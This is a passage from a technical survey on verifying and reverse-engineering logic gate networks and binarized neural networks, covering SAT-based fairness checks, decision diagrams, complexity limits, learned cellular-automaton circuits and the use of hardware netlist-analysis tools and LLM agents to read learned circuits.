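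The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person. To compare votes, it sorts each class's output bits so that the 1s come first. A class with more votes then has a 1 in some position where the other class has a 0. The solver looks for a pair of people who violate the property. A binary search over κ finds, to within 0.05, the lowest threshold at which no such pair exists.

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, and Kresse and colleagues trained five at every size. With a limit of eight hours, the fairness searches for gender and ethnicity went as follows:

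| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Classes | Finished within eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 | Up to 100 gates per layer; for gender, also one network with 150 |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 7 | 2 | All sizes |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 | All sizes |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 60,798 | 8 | 3 | All sizes |
| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 7 | 5 | All sizes |

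Many queries finished well before the time limit. Every fairness query on one of the largest COMPAS networks and one of the smallest German Credit networks took under ten seconds. That German Credit network was fair with respect to age at any confidence. Queries took longest when κ was close to the lowest safe threshold.

The robustness searches were usually slowest for ε = 1. For the larger German Credit networks, only some of the searches with higher ε finished. A proof is empty if no input reaches the required confidence, as happened in the two-class Adult networks when ε was 4 or 5. Kresse and colleagues checked for such cases and found none at their fairness thresholds.

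Much of the solver's work came from the vote count, which people designed. On the Adult data, enlarging the output layer greatly increased the solving time, while enlarging only the earlier layers increased it slightly. A larger output layer adds votes to sort and makes the confidence scale finer, which seems to have slowed the solver more than the additional learned gates did.

The comparison with ordinary networks is less clear than the title suggests. Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan had earlier reported only counterexamples and timeouts for ordinary networks of similar accuracy. With a straightforward encoding, they settled only one network, even with a three-day limit. But they were testing a stricter property, because they used no confidence threshold. Kresse and colleagues omitted a timing comparison with the closest earlier method because they couldn't reproduce its published times.

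The largest of these networks has 900 gates. A good MNIST classifier with learned wiring has 8,000, and the best CIFAR-10 network of Petersen and colleagues has 61 million, almost 70,000 times as many as the largest here. Difficulty also depends on the type of question. Jia and Rinard verified their evenly thinned MNIST network in 0.002 seconds per image, even though it has about 71,000 non-zero connections, or roughly 350,000 gates at five gates per connection. A question about one image fixes most of the input in advance, whereas a global question leaves two whole inputs unfixed.

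The questions researchers have answered about truth-table networks, which are close relatives of logic gate networks, are also local. These networks use filters with so few inputs that a program can write out each filter's full truth table and turn it into clauses. *Truth-Table Net* (Benamira, 2022) reports exact robustness checks that were fast and never timed out. *Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues) develops the design further, aiming to make verification scale.

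### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

A solver has to search again for every new question. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) instead does the difficult computation once, translating the network into a form that makes many questions easy to answer. The simplest such form is an ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests the input bits in a fixed order and merges identical parts. For the multiplexer, it tests s first, then a if s is 1 or b if s is 0.

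Counting works backwards through the diagram. Half of the inputs that reach the test of a end in 1, and so do half of those that reach the test of b, so we know that half of all eight inputs give 1 without having to list them. Shi and colleagues use a more compact form, the sentential decision diagram. This is a circuit in which the branches of an AND never share an input variable, so their counts multiply, and the branches of an OR are never true together, so their counts add.

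Shi and colleagues compiled small convolutional networks that tell two handwritten digits apart in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The weights were real numbers, but every neuron output 0 or 1. A network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy compiled into a diagram with 5,900 nodes. From the diagram, they computed the smallest set of pixels that fixes the network's answer for a given image. For one picture of a 0, three white pixels were enough, whatever the other 253 showed. They then filled in the other pixels to look like a 1, and the network still answered 0.

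Counting also showed that networks with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. Two networks for telling 1 from 2, trained from different random starting values, were 98.18% and 96.93% accurate. Over all 2^256 possible images, the minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the answer averaged 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second. Nearly all of those images look like noise, though, and on real test digits the averages were 4.47 and 2.61.

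The diagram for 0 and 1 also showed which pixels the network ignores. Some lay at the edge of the image, where no filter reached. Others were nearer the middle and fed only one filter in the second layer. That filter's output never affected the answer, so an analyst could safely delete it.

The diagrams can become very large. For a single neuron with integer weights, the diagram's size is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the weights' magnitudes and the threshold, so a neuron with weights of −1 and +1 is always manageable. Higher precision quickly becomes a problem. A neuron with 256 inputs compiled easily with two-digit weights, but all ten attempts with five-digit weights ran out of memory. Combining neurons into a network can also make the diagram grow exponentially, even if each neuron's diagram is small.

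### Worst-case limits

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare how hard it is to explain single decisions of different kinds of model. They consider decision diagrams that test no bit twice along a path, single threshold neurons, and ordinary multilayer networks, all with bits as inputs:

| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
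|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k bits flip the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular bits fix the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer bits fix the answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some bits fixed, how many inputs give 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

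Unless P = NP, no algorithm answers the NP-complete or coNP-complete questions quickly in every case. Researchers believe that the classes Σ₂ᵖ and #P are harder still. Even for a decision tree, finding the smallest set of bits that fixes an answer is hard. This doesn't conflict with the positive results of Audemard and colleagues, because a set with no superfluous bits is easy to find by dropping one bit at a time and checking whether the rest still fix the answer.

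Questions about a netlist are no easier to answer than questions about a multilayer network. Barceló and colleagues show how to convert any Boolean circuit into a network efficiently, so questions about networks are at least as hard as questions about circuits. A separate argument shows that circuits are hard. Given any formula F, we can add a new input z and build the circuit F AND z. When z is 0, the output is 0. Flipping some of the bits can change the output to 1 only if some assignment makes F true, so anyone who could always answer the first question in the table could solve SAT. Shi and colleagues prove similar results directly for Boolean formulas.

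Later work finds the same pattern for related problems. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies how much of an input could change without altering the decision. This problem is again NP-complete for multilayer networks and easy for decision diagrams and single neurons. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that cover only realistic inputs, which would rule out cases like the three-pixel explanation. This requires a second model to determine which inputs are realistic. If that model is a multilayer network, the problem is generally as hard as explaining a multilayer network, even when the classifier is a simple diagram.

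Barceló and colleagues stress that complexity is only a stand-in for what people mean by interpretability. Jia and Rinard's solving times show that trained networks can be far easier to solve than the worst case, although the German Credit timeouts show that even a few hundred gates can be too many for a solver.

### What a proof gives a reverse engineer

A proof answers only the question put to the solver. For example, a proof that a credit network's confident decisions never depend on ethnicity would not show whether the network ignores ethnicity altogether or uses it in a few votes that the others always outweigh. The proof's log lists the clauses that led to the contradiction, but a program can check every step without anyone learning what the gates do.

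An analyst can still use a solver to test ideas about the mechanism. To find out whether the network ignores ethnicity entirely, the analyst can drop the confidence threshold and ask whether changing ethnicity ever changes any vote. To test whether a group of gates compares two numbers, the analyst can build a standard comparator, connect it to the same inputs, and ask the solver for an input on which the outputs differ. Narodytska and colleagues give a formula for comparing two whole networks in this way, although their experiments cover only robustness. The analyst still has to choose the gates, guess the function and work out which wires carry which digits.

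Learned circuits are trained to be correct only on data like the training set, so a group of gates might act as a comparator on every realistic input but differ from one on inputs that never occur. An exact equivalence check would then reject "comparator" as a description, even though it is useful. Counting the inputs on which the gates and a comparator disagree would show how close the match is over all possible inputs, but measuring it over realistic inputs again requires a model of which inputs are realistic.

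## Case studies: learned circuits that people have read

Few people have read learned netlists closely enough to propose what a group of gates does, and they chose small circuits. The best-known examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold a few bits. At every step, each cell computes new bits from its own bits and those of its eight neighbours. All cells use the same rule, so one small circuit is enough to update the whole grid.

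*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google, 2025) trained such rules as logic gate networks with fixed wiring. Each rule has two stages. First, several small circuits, called perception kernels, combine a cell's bits with those of its neighbours. Then an update network computes the cell's new bits from its current bits and the kernels' outputs.

### A checkerboard from five gates

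In one experiment, the rule was trained to produce a 16 × 16 checkerboard made of 2 × 2 squares. Each cell had eight bits, the first of which was its colour. In each training run, the grid started from random bits, the rule ran for 20 steps, and only the final colours were compared with the target. The circuit could therefore use the other seven bits and the intermediate steps in any way that led to the right picture.

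The kernels and the update network together had about 3,000 gates. After training, Miotti and colleagues counted 22 active gates, excluding pass-throughs. They then removed every gate with no connection to the output, which left five.

The five gates are easy to read, but the circuit's behaviour isn't obvious from them alone. When the team watched the grid, the pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favours a direction. This is probably because every cell runs the same rule and starts from random bits, so only the edges of the grid can determine where the squares begin, and the pattern has to grow from an edge or corner.

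The same gates still produced the checkerboard on a grid four times larger, run for four times as many steps. When the team switched off a block of cells, the rest of the pattern survived, and the pattern repaired itself once the cells were switched back on. The rule also worked when only a random 60% of the cells updated at each step. These results all come from simulation, but a five-gate rule is small enough that someone could try to prove that the pattern always returns, which would be a stronger result than any number of successful runs.

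The other pictures took more gates, with 577 active gates for the outline of a lizard and 465 for a grid of coloured diagonal stripes. Miotti and colleagues suggest that more complex patterns need larger circuits. That may be true, but these counts are weak evidence for it. The two larger rules came from networks of roughly 4,500 gates with many more bits per cell, and there are no pruned counts for them. Pruning removed 17 of the checkerboard's 22 gates, so an unpruned count can be several times too high. The team also didn't explain how either of the larger circuits works, and people disagree about whether anything learned from the checkerboard applies to bigger networks.

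### The Game of Life, learned and designed

The same study includes a problem with a known answer, John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in the game is alive or dead. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell is alive too. The rule takes nine bits as input, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible inputs.

Miotti and colleagues trained a network on all 512 possible states of a cell and its eight neighbors in Conway's Game of Life, and the hardened circuit got every one right. Since there are no other inputs, this amounts to a proof that the circuit is correct. On larger grids it produced familiar shapes such as gliders, which move across the grid. Being able to read a rule may not be enough to foresee such behavior, since the game's rule takes only two sentences to state but few people would predict gliders from it.

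The learned circuit has 336 active gates out of a possible 3,199. (The layer sizes in the paper add up to only 2,415, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) To judge whether 336 is a lot, we can design a circuit by hand. Call the neighbours n1 to n8:

```
n1 + n2 + n3 = s1  + 2·c1       full adder, 5 gates
n4 + n5 + n6 = s2  + 2·c2       full adder, 5 gates
s1 + s2 + n7 = s3  + 2·c3       full adder, 5 gates
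s3 + n8      = low + 2·c4       half adder, 2 gates

one  = ((c1 OR c2) XOR (c3 OR c4))
       AND NOT ((c1 AND c2) OR (c3 AND c4))     7 gates

next = one AND (low OR alive)                   2 gates
```

Each adder replaces bits of equal value with one bit of that value and a carry worth twice as much. The number of live neighbours is therefore low + 2 × (c1 + c2 + c3 + c4). If exactly one carry is 1, the number is 2 or 3, and the low bit shows which. The last line computes whether the cell will be alive, which happens if it has three live neighbours, or if it has two and is already alive.

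Suppose n1, n4 and n8 are alive and the cell is dead. The first two adders give s1 = s2 = 1 with no carries. The third adds these to get s3 = 0 and c3 = 1. The half adder gives low = 1 and c4 = 0. One carry is set and the low bit is 1, so the cell comes to life. Without n8 the low bit would be 0, and the cell would stay dead.

The whole circuit has 17 + 7 + 2 = 26 gates, and there may be a smaller one. The learned circuit is about 13 times as large.

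Part of the difference comes from how the gates are counted. The designed circuit's 26 gates absorb every NOT into a neighbouring gate, whereas the count of 336 leaves out only pass-throughs, so it probably includes inverters and any constants. It may also include gates that have no effect on the output, such as one whose output goes only to a pass-through that copies its other input. The team reports a pruned count for the checkerboard but not for Life. If pruning left the same share of gates in both, the Life circuit would shrink to about 76 gates, still nearly three times as many as the designed one. This is only a rough guess, because the two networks are so different.

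The loss also did not reward small circuits. It measured only the errors in the predicted grid, so a circuit of 336 gates that is right in all 512 cases scores as well as a correct one with 26.

The wiring may also have made a compact counter hard to build. Each kernel in the Life network is a tree with layers of 8, 4, 2 and 1 gates. Each of the eight gates in the first layer apparently pairs the cell with one neighbour, so every neighbour enters the tree once. A tree like this can compute the low bit of the count, using XOR in the later layers, but it can't compute a carry. The carry of a full adder is 1 when at least two of three bits are 1. A tree has to merge two of those bits into one bit before it brings in the third. The carry depends on whether none, one or both of the merged bits are 1, and a single bit can't distinguish three cases.

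The update network therefore has to compute the count from the outputs of 16 kernels. Some kernels could each copy one neighbour, and the update network could then add the copies. But the update network's wiring is fixed in advance, often at random, so it may not bring together the three wires an adder needs.

It is not known whether the learned circuit counts live neighbours. Miotti and colleagues published a drawing of the gates but didn't say what any part of it does. The circuit has only nine inputs, so an analyst could find out fairly easily by computing every gate's output in all 512 cases and picking out the wires that depend only on the number of live neighbours. A wire that matches the low bit of that number, or one that is 1 for two or three live neighbours, would be good evidence of counting.

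Logic synthesis could probably shrink the circuit a great deal, but it wouldn't answer this question, because a synthesis tool could remove whatever method the network had learned. If the tool turned the 336 gates into something like the 26-gate adder, the result would only show that the function has such a circuit, which we already know.

The Life experiment shows that gradient descent can find an exact circuit for a small function. It tests readability less well, because everyone involved already knew the rule.

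### Rules from tabular data

With tabular data, nobody knows the right rule in advance, but the inputs have names. A row might describe a patient by age, blood pressure and a few test results. Each wire into the first gates then has a plain meaning, such as "age is above 70", which solves part of the problem of assigning meaning to the circuit.

Yue and Jha (2024) developed the design mentioned earlier for such data in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*. The network learns thresholds and wiring as well as gates. Training alternates between choosing the gates and choosing the connections, and also determines which gate outputs count as votes for which class.

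An invented example shows what comes out. Suppose a network predicts whether a patient is at high or low risk, and training has produced these rules:

```
high risk:  age > 70 AND NOT exercises
            creatinine > 1.8
low risk:   NOT (creatinine > 1.8 OR smokes)
```

A 75-year-old who doesn't exercise, doesn't smoke and has a creatinine level of 1.2 gets one vote for each class. A person can follow each rule and see at once that the two votes cancel out. With dozens of rules per class, each rule would still be clear, but it would be much harder to see why one class wins.

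Several features of the method keep the rules short. A rule built from three layers of two-input gates can involve at most eight threshold tests. Yue and Jha also feed threshold tests directly into the middle layers, so an attribute needn't pass through every layer. During training, some thresholds move outside the range of the data. Their tests then become constants, so the attribute may drop out of the rule. SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, then simplifies the formulas.

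The team compared eight methods on 20 datasets, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the classes so that large classes don't count more than small ones. The new networks had the best average rank, 2.3, followed by the original gate networks with 3.9, random forests with 4.0 and ordinary neural networks with 4.2. But on a task with the 26 letters of the alphabet, the new networks reached 69.1% and ordinary ones 94.7%.

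Yue and Jha printed diagrams of three trained networks:

| Task | Attributes used | Balanced accuracy of the printed network | Average over four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis, three classes | 10 of 15 | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Heart failure | 6 of 11 | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| Liver disease | 5 of 10 | 72.5% | 66.5% |

All three networks were more accurate than the average network for their task, so a typical run may not produce such good examples. Their accuracy is also modest. The cirrhosis model is often wrong, however well a doctor understands its diagram.

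The paper doesn't report how many rules the networks contain or how long the formulas are. The closest measure it gives is the number of operations per prediction, counting each comparison, gate and addition as one. The networks needed between 39 operations, for the liver data, and 422, for a set of satellite images. A decision tree needed between one and six, because each prediction follows a single path through the tree.

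Decision trees are the natural alternative for anyone who wants a readable model, and they were also smaller overall. On the liver data, the average tree stored about 15 numbers and was 63.9% accurate, while the average gate network stored 98 and was 66.5% accurate. The gate networks clearly did better across the 20 datasets, where the trees had an average rank of only 6.1. But the comparison doesn't establish whether readers would find a gain of this size worth the extra effort of reading a gate network.

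Yue and Jha's *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) extends the design to predict a number instead of a class. The network multiplies each rule's output by a learned weight and adds the results. The rules are still Boolean, but the last step is a weighted sum, as in an ordinary neuron.

*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (Yue and Jha, 2025) applies the method to 51 time-series datasets. Standard software first reduces each series to at most 40 summary statistics, and the network tests these statistics, not the raw measurements, against thresholds. Computing the statistics took about 11.5 milliseconds per series with the larger toolkit, while the gate network took 24 microseconds on an ordinary processor, so most of the computation happens outside the netlist. People wrote and documented the code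 that computes the statistics, but a rule about an unfamiliar statistic is harder to interpret than one about a patient's age.

With 40 statistics, the networks averaged 78.7% balanced accuracy, slightly behind random forests (79.2%) and support vector machines (79.5%). The paper also reports the best of ten runs, where the gate networks came first with 81.1%. This figure overestimates accuracy on new data, because the best run was chosen by its score on the test set.

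The paper contains two diagrams, both of networks that classify electricity readings from freezers. One network uses 8 of 25 features and is 99.8% accurate, and the other uses 6 of 20 and is 94.4% accurate. Most networks in the study were probably larger than these. The average network with 40 statistics used about 55,000 basic gate operations per prediction. Judging by the figures for decision trees in the 2024 study, one comparison takes about 183 such operations, so 55,000 would be enough for around 300 comparisons, too many for a clear diagram.

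Neither the 2024 study nor the time-series study reports a test with human readers. In such a test, people could use the diagram to predict the model's answer for a new case, or to find an error planted in the rules. Yue and Jha call the networks interpretable because the finished model is a logical formula, but the theoretical results on formulas suggest that this alone doesn't make questions about the model easy to answer.

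### Circuits found by evolution

Long before gradient descent could train logic gates, engineers were trying to understand circuits that nobody had designed. Those circuits came from genetic algorithms, which test a population of designs, keep the best, and copy, combine and randomly change them to make the next generation.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to set the configuration of an FPGA directly. He loaded every candidate onto a real chip and measured how well it worked. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a block of 10 × 10 cells and no clock. In ordinary digital circuits, a clock gives each signal time to settle before the next step begins, so small differences in delay don't matter. Without a clock, the evolved circuit could use those differences.

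The circuit worked well but was hard to explain. To find the parts that mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still told the tones apart. Many cells were unnecessary, but a few were necessary even though no path of wires connected them to the rest of the working circuit. They presumably influenced it physically, perhaps through the power supply or stray signals between neighbouring parts of the chip.

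The netlist therefore didn't fully describe the circuit's behaviour. Miotti and colleagues pruned the checkerboard circuit by removing everything without a connection to the output. Doing the same here would have deleted those cells and damaged the circuit.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later ran a wider range of tests on the circuit. They argued that analysis can answer useful questions even while parts of the mechanism remain obscure. For example, if engineers know how a circuit is likely to fail, they can add a second circuit that detects the failure and resets the original. This second circuit may be simple enough to verify formally.

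The netlist is a complete description of the models in this field, which don't have the hidden influences found in Thompson's circuit. Training treats each gate as a truth table, and software that runs the finished network looks up exactly those values. A clocked chip should give the same answers. Evolved hardware is still relevant because nothing makes a search follow the conventions that help people read each other's designs.

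Julian Miller and colleagues studied this second problem by itself. They evolved adders and multipliers from ideal gates, so the circuits could not rely on hidden physical effects, and tested them on every possible input. In 2000 they reported multipliers for three-bit numbers that used about 20% fewer two-input gates than the best conventional design they knew of.

A multiplier for two-bit numbers shows how a smaller circuit can become less recognisable. Write the numbers as a1 a0 and b1 b0. The textbook circuit uses four ANDs to multiply the digits and two half adders to add the results, which makes eight gates. This version needs seven:

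```
p0 = a0 AND b0
h  = a1 AND b1
p1 = (a1 AND b0) XOR (a0 AND b1)
p2 = h AND NOT p0
p3 = h AND p0
```

The circuit leaves out the carry from the middle column. That carry is 1 only when all four input bits are 1, which is exactly when h and p0 are both 1, so the top two digits can use p0 instead. An analyst who searched this netlist for half adders would find none that matches the textbook layout. To understand the circuit, the analyst would have to notice this coincidence, which depends on the numbers having just two digits.

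Miller and colleagues hoped to learn general design principles by evolving circuits for the same function at increasing sizes and looking for what stayed the same. They could infer the ripple-carry principle, in which each digit passes its carry to the next, from evolved adders for one-bit and two-bit numbers. Engineers had known that principle for decades, which made it easy to recognise. The evolved multipliers were more efficient than conventional ones, but it was harder to extract a principle from them because nobody knew what it should look like.

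The same approach could help with learned netlists. An analyst could train networks for several sizes of one problem and search for a group of gates that appears once in the smallest circuit, twice in the next, and so on. This wouldn't work for a single image classifier, which has no obvious series of smaller versions.

### A language model in gates

The circuits so far perform narrow tasks, and the only language model in this group is unpublished. In *All of Am8ryllis's Comments + Replies*, the forum user Am8ryllis describes a fairly small model that processes text one byte at a time and consists only of AND gates and inverters. Am8ryllis gave no figures for its size or accuracy and was still building tools to simplify and analyse it, so the description is evidence that someone has built such a model, but not that anyone can read one.

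Am8ryllis had explained the reasons for the project in *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* (2022). According to the post, transformers are hard to understand because they have no well-defined state that passes from one word to the next, their weights are continuous, and every output of a layer depends at least slightly on every input.

The proposed alternative is a recurrent network. Its weights would be −1, 0 or +1, most of them 0, and the values it carries from one step to the next would be bits. As in a binarized network, the neurons then become adders and comparisons, which synthesis tools can simplify. The finished model is a finite state machine, meaning a circuit that moves between a limited number of states. An analyst could feed it one byte and see exactly which bits of the state changed. (Other researchers have instead tried to obtain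 rules from transformers after training.)

In the post, Am8ryllis anticipates the objection that the result would still be a huge mass of gates. Am8ryllis replies that SAT solvers could work on the model, and that a sufficiently sparse circuit would tend to separate into modules that people could study individually. The second point is the more important one, though Am8ryllis had no firm argument for it and called it an intuition. Global questions about some networks of a few hundred gates are already hard for solvers, so a language model would probably have to divide into nearly independent parts before solvers were of much use.

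Readers of the post disagreed about how using bits would affect superposition, though none of them had measurements. Charlie Steiner argued that features interfere more when a network has fewer possible values to represent them, so a coarser network would need many more neurons and wouldn't be easier to interpret. Another commenter guessed that such a network might need 10,000 times as many weights but saw this as a possible strength, because each weight would do less and be easier to label. Am8ryllis expected most of the weights to be 0 and to disappear during simplification, and didn't see why bits should reduce the room for superposition so much.

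In a later discussion, Am8ryllis was more cautious and called the gate form "differently difficult" instead of clearly better. Vaniver, another forum user, replied that the subject matter limits how simple a model can be. The rule for Life fits into 26 gates because the game is simple, but a circuit that predicts text well has to contain a lot of information about language, whatever components it is made of.

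## Testing hardware reverse-engineering methods on learned netlists

A trained gate network is a netlist, so an engineer could load one into the standard analysis tools today. No published study seems to have done this. Until one does, we can only predict the outcome by comparing what the tools assume about a circuit with how training produces one, and a single experiment could overturn those predictions.

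Learned netlists do have one advantage, since whoever trains a gate network has the exact list of gates. According to Karadağ and colleagues, almost all the reverse-engineering methods assume a netlist without errors. Analysts rarely get one from a chip, because dust or uneven etching can hide a wire from the microscope.

### What the tools look for

Several partitioning methods assume that gates inside a module have more connections to each other than to the rest of the circuit. A flat logic gate network with random wiring has little of this structure. If an analyst divides such a network into ten equal parts without looking at the wiring, about nine in ten wires will cross between parts. A clustering program would cut fewer wires, because some divisions of any random graph cut fewer than others, but its groups would mostly reflect chance.

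Some tools also use the positions of gates on the chip, since related gates usually sit close together. Fieldhouse and Tang found that the usual design, six layers of 64,000 gates each, was hard to route in their manufacturing process, so they switched to 18 layers of 4,000. One would expect this difficulty in a circuit without local clusters.

Training might still create some clusters. It can't add wires when the wiring is fixed, but it effectively removes them whenever a gate becomes a constant or a pass-through, and the wires that remain might form clusters. Learned wiring, as in the networks of Fojcik and colleagues, gives training more ways to form them. But the loss depends only on whether the network's answers are correct, so it is the same whether a function is scattered across the whole network or contained in a compact module.

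Petersen and colleagues made the circuits of their convolutional networks easier to route by allowing no connections between groups of channels until the network adds up the votes. A network of width 256 therefore consists of 32 circuits that share only their inputs, and a clustering tool should find them immediately. Because the groups were created to simplify routing, an analyst would have no reason to expect each one to have its own function.

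Other methods look for words, which are groups of bits that form a number. In a designed datapath, every bit of a word goes through the same computation, so the logic around each bit is similar. In a flat gate network, training chooses each gate separately and the wiring differs everywhere, so any similarity would mostly be coincidence. Convolutional networks are again the exception, because they repeat the same small tree of gates at every position in the image.

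The largest MNIST network of Petersen and colleagues shows how much reading this could save. Of its 3,216,128 trained gates, 2,386,944 belong to copies of just 3,328 trees with seven gates each. An analyst who matched up the copies would have 23,296 gates to read in that part of the network, and perhaps fewer kinds of tree, given the repeated gate patterns that Park and colleagues found. Another 255,744 gates are the fixed ORs that shrink the image. The other 573,440 sit in three final layers with random wiring and no copies, and reading them would be nearly all of the work. (This breakdown assumes a width of 256, which reproduces the published total exactly, although the paper's table of settings gives 1,024.)

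Shared control signals are another common clue. When sixteen multiplexers switch a 16-bit number, one select wire feeds all of them. In a network with random wiring, a wire feeds two gates in the next layer on average. If each connection is an independent random draw, the chance that even one wire in a network of 384,000 gates feeds 16 or more is below 1 in 1,000. Synthesis may later produce some busier wires, but such a wire would be weak evidence of control, because removing the pass-throughs merges copies of a signal into one wire.

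Tools find adders by searching for typical patterns of XOR and carry gates. A half adder consists of an XOR and an AND that read the same two wires. A layer of n gates that reads n wires has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of gates, and each gate draws its inputs at random from n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wires. The expected number of gate pairs with the same two inputs is therefore one, however wide the layer is, so textbook half adders should be almost absent.

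But false alarms would be common. In a designed circuit, an XOR that feeds another XOR often belongs to an adder. In a learned layer of 64,000 gates, if all 16 gate types were equally frequent, nearly 1,900 XOR or XNOR gates would have another XOR or XNOR gate as an input by chance.

Matching against a library of known parts has a related weakness. *AppGNN* (2022) points out that these methods depend heavily on the library's size and quality, and that even two 12-bit adders can differ in structure and number of gates. Nobody has a library of learned logic, and in an existing library any group of two or three gates will match something, while larger groups will probably match nothing. The method in *AppGNN* is designed for circuits that are only approximately correct, so it is one of the better candidates for a first trial.

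Tools for finding control logic look for feedback loops, because a state machine computes its next state from its current one. Most gate networks are combinational, meaning signals run from input to output without loops or memory, so they have no state machine. The recurrent translator and the cellular automata do have state, but in a cellular automaton every cell and its neighbours depend on each other, so the whole grid forms one large loop. Karadağ and colleagues note that real chips often form a single large loop too, which makes methods that expect a small, separate loop fail.

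The parts that people designed should be the easiest to recover. Fieldhouse and Tang built their vote counters from the half-adder and full-adder cells of a standard library, so the cell types in their netlist identify the adders. Once an analyst has found the counters, they can see which output gates vote for the same class. Tracing one vote back through a flat six-layer network leads to at most 63 gates and 64 input bits.

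Input codes should also survive. A pixel's "brighter than 0.5" wire can be 1 only if its "brighter than 0.25" wire is also 1. Even if the input wires had lost their names, an analyst could run a few thousand images through the circuit and use such implications to work out which wires probably belong to the same pixel.

### What language models can recover

Reverse-engineering tools have improved quickly, at least on designed circuits. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) use language models to turn anonymous two-input gates back into register-transfer-level code, in which designers write additions and conditions on whole numbers. Their system, LOCA, first groups registers that seem to belong together. For each group, it cuts out a logic cone, all the logic that determines the next values of those registers. One agent rewrites each cone, and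 a formal tool either proves the new version equivalent or returns a counterexample. More agents then assemble and simplify the results.

A proof of equivalence is a weak test by itself, because an exact copy of the gates would pass it. Efe and colleagues therefore also measure compression:

R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the recovered code) / (Boolean operators in the netlist)

A copy of the netlist has R = 0. Code that replaces a chain of XORs and ANDs with "counter + 1" has R close to 1. A run succeeds if the proof is completed and R is above 0.6.

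LOCA succeeded on 17 of 21 combinations of language model and design, compared with 6 when the model was given the whole netlist at once. The largest circuit that the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and an earlier version recovered a processor with 20,794 gates in one of two runs. Small circuits could also be hard to recover. Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to recover a 111-gate controller in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed in all three, while GPT-6.1-sol recovered it every time.

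Of the five ways tested to divide the netlist, only taking the cones for groups of related registers led to recovery. Ordinary graph partitions failed even though they made each task smaller. Feedforward gate networks have no registers to group, so they can't be divided this way. The cone for each vote would be small enough, with at most 63 gates against LOCA's limit of 600, but a typical flat network has 64,000 votes, and nobody knows whether any of the cones would compress.

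Finding out would be cheap, since the median LOCA run with Claude Haiku 5.5 cost between 4 and 71 cents, depending on the design. If the best proven rewriting of a learned cone had nearly as many operators as the cone has gates, the cone probably wouldn't contain arithmetic or any other familiar operation. A high R would need checking, because a model can also lower the operator count by writing out a table. An odd arrangement of gates might not prevent recovery, since Efe and colleagues found that rearranging a netlist without changing its function did not stop LOCA on the designs they tested.

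### Getting the neurons back from a binarized network

Binarized networks suit hardware tools much better, because their netlists consist mostly of adders. Take the example neuron with weights (+, −, +, +, −), which fires when at least three of its five literals are true. One circuit for it is:

```
x1 + (NOT x2) + x3  = s1 + 2·c1      full adder
s1 + x4 + (NOT x5)  = s2 + 2·c2      full adder

y = (c1 AND c2) OR (s2 AND (c1 OR c2))
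```

An analyst who has only the gates would start from the XOR patterns and find two candidate full adders. Each has three inputs, so eight cases are enough to confirm it. Adding the two equations cancels s1 and gives

x1 + (NOT x2) + x3 + x4 + (NOT x5) = s2 + 2·c1 + 2·c2

The wires s2, c1 and c2 therefore hold the number of true literals. Trying their eight combinations shows that y is 1 exactly when this number is at least 3. The inverters give the signs of the weights and the last line gives the threshold, so the analyst has recovered the whole neuron.

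The same reasoning works for a neuron with hundreds of inputs. Each adder needs only a local check, and the equations can still be summed, so no solver has to handle the whole counter at once. The first layer's outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the analyst can proceed layer by layer.

The library has to cover many variants. Synthesis tools often absorb an inverter into the gates around it, so the analyst must recognise adders with inverted inputs or outputs. The analyst must also undo any factoring. Counters on FPGAs may not use full adders. In *Efficient FPGA Implementation of Binarized Neural Networks*, Tanigawa, Noda and Ishiura propose wider counters because a three-input adder leaves part of a large lookup table unused.

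Some details of the original network can't be recovered from the netlist, though losing them doesn't affect what the network computes. The normalization constants have been merged into the thresholds. We also can't tell from the netlist whether training produced a particular neuron or one with every weight flipped, a matching threshold and an inverted output, because both compute the same function.

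This method works only if the weights are part of the wiring. Many accelerators store them in memory instead, so that one circuit can serve many neurons. Each weight then needs a gate that compares it with its input, and Petersen and colleagues put the total at about eight gates per weight, including the counter. Such a chip's netlist shows how a neuron works but doesn't contain the weights. An attacker may be able to measure them. *Leaky Nets* (2021) reports exactly recovering a two-layer MNIST network with binary weights from the device's power consumption and timing.

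Either route gives the analyst the rows of weights that training produced. Interpretability research on ordinary networks starts at the same point, with the weights known and their meaning unknown. The people who trained the network already have these weights, so they might learn nothing new even if module identification succeeded completely.

### Shrinking a learned netlist

Logic synthesis is the only hardware technique that researchers commonly apply to gate networks. When Petersen and colleagues applied it to their largest MNIST network, it removed more than three quarters of the gates, many of them constants, pass-throughs or gates with no connection to the output. Such trivial gates are more common in deeper networks, so a deep network can contain much less logic to read than its size after training suggests.

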